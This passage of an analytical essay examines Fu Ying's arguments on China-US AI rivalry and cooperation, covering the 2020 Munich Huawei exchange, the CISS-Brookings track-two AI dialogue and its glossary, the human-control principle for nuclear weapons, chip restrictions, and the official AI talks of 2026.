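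The analogy's other weakness is the supplier's relationship with its own government. In Munich, Pelosi, Trump administration officials and lawmakers from both parties warned allies that China's leaders could force Huawei to follow their orders, according to C4ISRNET's *‘Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump see Huawei the same.’* (2020). The main fear was espionage (Axios, 2020). Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that the government had never asked companies to spy on other countries and never would. This assurance is hard to rely on because Huawei could not expect to defeat a secret order in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

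Fu could have replied that American agencies can also compel American companies to hand over data, and that China bought from those companies anyway. That reply has some merit, but American companies can fight such orders in court, and sometimes do. Fu's question about democracy's fragility also does not address the security concern, since a foreign power can spy on a stable country or threaten to cut off its spare parts in a crisis.

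Schäuble said he agreed with everything Pelosi had said, but he wanted diversity among suppliers, so that Europe would not have to choose between Silicon Valley and China's state-controlled model. Britain had just tried something similar by capping Huawei's share of its 5G networks at 35%, as McNeice noted. Five months later the government dropped the cap and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027.

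Fu's claim that technology is a tool is harder to defend for AI than for 5G. A 5G network transmits whatever people say, whereas a language model generates its own answers, and its developers influence what those answers leave out. A country that adopts a model trained to avoid certain political subjects may also import some of that censorship.

### How the press covered Munich

Chinese state media treated the exchange as a victory for Fu. CGTN's *Fu Ying hits back at Pelosi's 'Huawei threat' claim* (2020) mentioned "spontaneous applause" for Fu but left out Pelosi's answer. McNeice, in China Daily, quoted Fu at length and Pelosi's speech more briefly, and also left out her answer. A Chinese website for learners of English reported in its headline that Fu had retorted on the spot and won applause. CGTN Africa's *The true definition of the ‘Pelosi free enterprise mode’?*, however, did address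 Pelosi's answer, disputing her remark about free enterprise.

Pelosi's answer confirms the applause, since she began by addressing the people "applauding back there". But the audience also applauded Schäuble when he said he did not want China's degree of central control in Europe, and Limbourg when he challenged Fu about media access. The report on Wenxuecity, apparently by Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, included all three rounds of applause, Pelosi's reply and Schäuble's wink at Fu afterwards.

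In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post also led with Fu's question and did not report Pelosi's answer. Its reporter was more critical of the Chinese delegation than state media were, and noted that Wang Yi had taken no questions after his speech. The full version on LINE Today has one sentence about the AI session, calling it a side event that Fu "co-hosted" with Schmidt.

Western outlets mostly focused on Pelosi. CityNews' *US's Pelosi urges countries to steer clear of Huawei for 5G* (2020) led with her warning, while Axios and C4ISRNET stressed how unusual it was for her to agree with President Trump. GZERO Media's *New Cold War?*, an analysis of technology at the conference, covered Pelosi, Huawei and Wang Yi but did not mention Fu or the town hall.

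The Huawei exchange drew more press attention than the AI town hall, though no viewing figures are available for either. *My take-aways from 2020 Munich Security Conference* (2020), Fu's own account, also discusses the exchange but does not mention the town hall. Fu wrote that Pelosi had been "parroting the prepared script" and seemed to have trouble answering. She acknowledged that some people had defended the American position and complained that China shuts out Western media.

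## Rivalry and cooperation between China and the United States

Fu Ying argues that people can keep control of AI only if China and the United States work together, and that Washington chose the rivalry that hinders this cooperation. No record from either conference contains the whole argument, which she makes most fully in her essays and in remarks elsewhere.

In December 2019, two months before the Munich town hall, Fu wrote that China and the United States first had to decide whether to face AI together or "turn each other into enemies". The United States led in research and semiconductors, while China had the largest market of users, which let its companies improve their algorithms faster. Between 2013 and 2017, Chinese and American researchers had written about 4,000 AI papers together. She concluded that if the two countries stopped working together, both would suffer, and so would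 progress in general.

Her conclusion has changed little since then, but she now describes a greater danger. At the New Economy Forum in Beijing in November 2019, she asked whether the two countries would use technology to weaken or harm each other. In Paris in February 2025, she warned that if countries stay at odds, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". According to CISS, she had already said this when she met Kissinger and Schmidt in 2019, but it does not appear in the article she published a month later.

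Fu's argument depends on the claims that both countries have an interest in safe AI, that they can cooperate on it while they compete, and that the United States is the main obstacle. A reader can accept the first two claims without accepting the third.

### A shared interest in safety

Americans who have taken part in unofficial talks with Fu's centre mostly agree that both countries have a real interest in cooperating. R. David Edelman, a former US official, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks are based on mutual interest rather than trust. Both governments worry that terrorists could use AI to build biological weapons or to hack, and both want to avoid an accidental war. Xiao Qian of CISS gives another reason in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). As AI systems become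 more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack.

The two sides have disagreed more about how urgent the problem is. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the talks, said he did not believe current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. Ryan Hass of Brookings had found his Chinese colleagues more sceptical of AGI than the Americans. A government that thinks such systems are far off has less reason to make concessions now to control them. The gap seems to have narrowed since. In September 2026 Xiao Qian pointed out that the heads of two leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had begun to speak publicly about AGI and the need for safety testing.

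### The CISS and Brookings dialogue

The dialogue that Fu and John Allen initially led is the best evidence that Chinese and American experts can cooperate during a rivalry. Xiao Qian described how it began in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar. After the AI session at the World Peace Forum in July 2019, Brookings asked Fu whether it could hold talks with her institution on AI and national security. The automated transcript garbles this passage, but its meaning is fairly clear. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the talks for Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each country armed because the other did. He thought norms for nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and then spread, and he hoped norms for AI would do the same. Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo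 Foundation, paid for the meetings, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

The teams first met in Beijing in October 2019 and then in Munich on 14 February 2020, the day before the town hall. They discussed which uses of AI weapons should be off limits, how people should supervise such weapons, and limits on the data used to train AI. They also discussed proportionality, the rule in the law of war that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. According to CISS, the scholars agreed that people should supervise AI weapons and take part in decisions made with AI, and that international rules should require this. Only "most" of them thought that China and the United States should work together to reduce the risks.

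According to the same account, Fu and Allen led the two teams, but Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor, is listed as the Chinese team leader. Fu probably headed the delegation and left the detailed discussion to Li. Two other members were engineers at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. By 2024 the team included two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The talks were unofficial, but the Chinese participants included people with military ties as well as scholars.

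The participants kept the talks private for the first few years. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole considered among the most useful things they did. A country that believes the other is rushing ahead without understanding the dangers has a reason to neglect safety too, and the memos weakened that reason. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games about accidents with AI weapons in which nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. At some meetings, Chinese and American players were on the same team.

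The most concrete result of the talks is a shared glossary. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. They published the glossary in August 2024, after five years of work. By comparison, the five recognised nuclear powers took about ten years to produce a glossary of nuclear terms. Fu later wrote that the participants also worked on norms, such as a ban on using AI weapons against nuclear power plants and large dams. Neither government has adopted that ban. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that tension between the two countries had limited what the talks achieved.

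By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds, the latest in Venice in October 2024. The twelfth took place in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, where each side defined nine terms for AI risks, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A round in Dubai followed in November. At the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 people discussed loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, and nuclear and biological risks, according to CISS (2026).

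Fu and John Allen no longer seem to run the project. Allen left Brookings in 2022, and Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, now heads the American side. Fu is not on the 2024 list of the Chinese team. Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke beside Kahl in Dubai, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Human control over nuclear weapons

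In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that participants in the unofficial talks had reached the same view and that he was "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, credited the glossary with the progress.

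Neither man showed how the idea got from the scholars to the presidents, and other evidence suggests that it need not have come from the scholars. In March 2021 the NSCAI, the commission that had hosted Fu in Munich, advised Washington to reaffirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from China and Russia. The Pentagon put a similar commitment in its 2022 nuclear review, when Kahl was its head of policy and had not yet joined the dialogue, so the American half of the agreement was already government policy. The talks may have helped more on the Chinese side, where officials had said less, but CISS's April 2024 summary of the results of the first nine rounds did not list a principle on nuclear launch.

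American and Chinese experts also met outside the Brookings and CISS talks. DefenseScoop (2024) covered an unofficial meeting of AI experts from the two countries in Thailand, and the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs had its own series, described in its *Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025). The CISS and Brookings talks probably helped make the principle familiar to people who advise both governments. As Edelman said, such talks are useful partly because governments can deny any connection with them, so stronger evidence may never appear.

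The principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI may still shape the warnings and options that a president sees beforehand. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The two governments did not announce a way to verify compliance.

### Whether Washington is the main obstacle

Fu has some strong evidence for blaming Washington. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the NSCAI's 2021 report urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Fu wrote in her later essay that the US government had "shown little willingness" to discuss AI governance with China.

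That last complaint was too broad even then. The Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called them "shambolic" and said the two sides had expected different agendas. China protested against American technology restrictions, while the Americans had come to discuss risk. Beijing has also broken off talks. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Fu leaves these decisions out of her account, though they closed the kind of channel she says the world needs.

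Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had issued and publicly discussed its policies on military AI, and that the participants were still waiting for China to do the same. Fu can cite the position papers on military AI and AI ethics that China published in 2021 and 2022. But in those papers China called on all countries to behave well, and a rival would learn more from the rules China sets for its own forces.

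Fu attributes American hostility partly to a misreading of China's 2017 AI plan. She wrote in 2019 that the plan aims to make China "a" centre of AI innovation by 2030, not "the" only one. The Chinese word *zhuyao* can mean either "major" or "main", which supports her point about the translation. But the plan also calls for Chinese AI as a whole to reach a world-leading level by that year, so even an accurate translation would have given American officials reason to see China as a competitor. Fu accepted that China could help by publishing good translations of its major documents.

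### The fear of helping a rival

Many American officials worry that cooperation will help China catch up. Joint research spreads knowledge, and even safety work can do so. A good test of a dangerous ability shows what a model can do, and a method that makes a model obedient usually makes it more useful too. Common rules could also slow the leader more than the follower. President Donald Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, just after he and Xi agreed on a system of AI alerts. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

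Fu replies that restrictions hurt both sides. She says they push China to find other partners or build its own technology, which weakens American companies. In Paris she added that they poison the atmosphere for cooperation. There she also called geopolitics a third level of AI risk, after the risks from how people use AI and from how the technology develops.

The economic half of this reply is only partly convincing. American firms lose sales, but the restrictions hurt Chinese developers more. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Americans who want to slow China's AI development would consider that delay a success. Her safety argument is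 stronger, because governments that share no information will tend to assume the worst about each other's systems.

The risk of talks also depends on what the two sides share. Agreeing on what "loss of control" means, or warning each other about an accident, reveals very little. Former US officials interviewed by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that safety talks would help the United States learn about China's advances and weaknesses. This answers the American objection well, though it may not make the talks more attractive to China.

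### Fu at Munich in 2025 and 2026

Fu's panel at the 2025 Munich conference was about maritime disputes, mostly those in the South China Sea, and the CISS summary of it does not mention AI. The other speakers included the Philippine foreign secretary, Singapore's defence minister and the US senator Chris Coons. When the discussion turned to Washington, Fu said, "The U.S. has launched this strategic competition with China," according to the Chinese news site Newsgd. She added that China had not accepted "competition" as a definition of the relationship and preferred "peaceful coexistence, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation".

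Her choice of words still matters for AI. American officials usually treat competition as a fact and try to keep it separate from talks about shared dangers. China has often made such talks depend on the relationship as a whole, so a dispute over Taiwan can end talks about nuclear weapons. Beijing has a reason to object to the word "competition", since accepting it could look like accepting the chip restrictions that come with it. But some of Fu's colleagues have dropped the objection. Sun writes about cooperating "even under conditions of strategic competition", and another contributor to the same CISS report calls the relationship "coopetition".

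After the conference she published *Reflections on Attending the 61st Munich Security Conference* (2025) on the CISS website. She wrote mainly about Vice President JD Vance's speech and how it shocked Europeans, and did not mention AI. She attributed American rivalry with China to a misjudgement of China's intentions, much as she had in 2019. She was in Munich from 13 February, when the twelfth round of the AI dialogue opened there, but no available source shows that she attended it.

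Her 2026 reflections, as China Policy summarises them, were again mostly about Europe and the United States. She thought American statements on China had been cautious but that Washington's Asia-Pacific strategy was still competitive at its core. The summary does not mention AI, and it mentions technology only briefly, as something Washington uses to pressure China and as a field in which China could cooperate with others.

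Others reported extensive discussion of AI at Munich that year. An article in China-US Focus (2026) named "models, computing power, and chips" as the conference's new keywords. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026), a researcher in Shanghai, described European and American experts who worried about misuse of openly released models. He acknowledged that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing safety evaluations, which put Chinese participants at a disadvantage in these debates. He also called changing American policy on AI safety a major source of uncertainty.

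### Relations in late 2026

Rivalry and cooperation have both intensified since. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

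Yet the two governments are talking about AI again. They agreed in May to start an official dialogue and held the first session as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the nuclear principle of 2024 and close to what the scholars in Munich had agreed on in February 2020. It is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds would count as involved.
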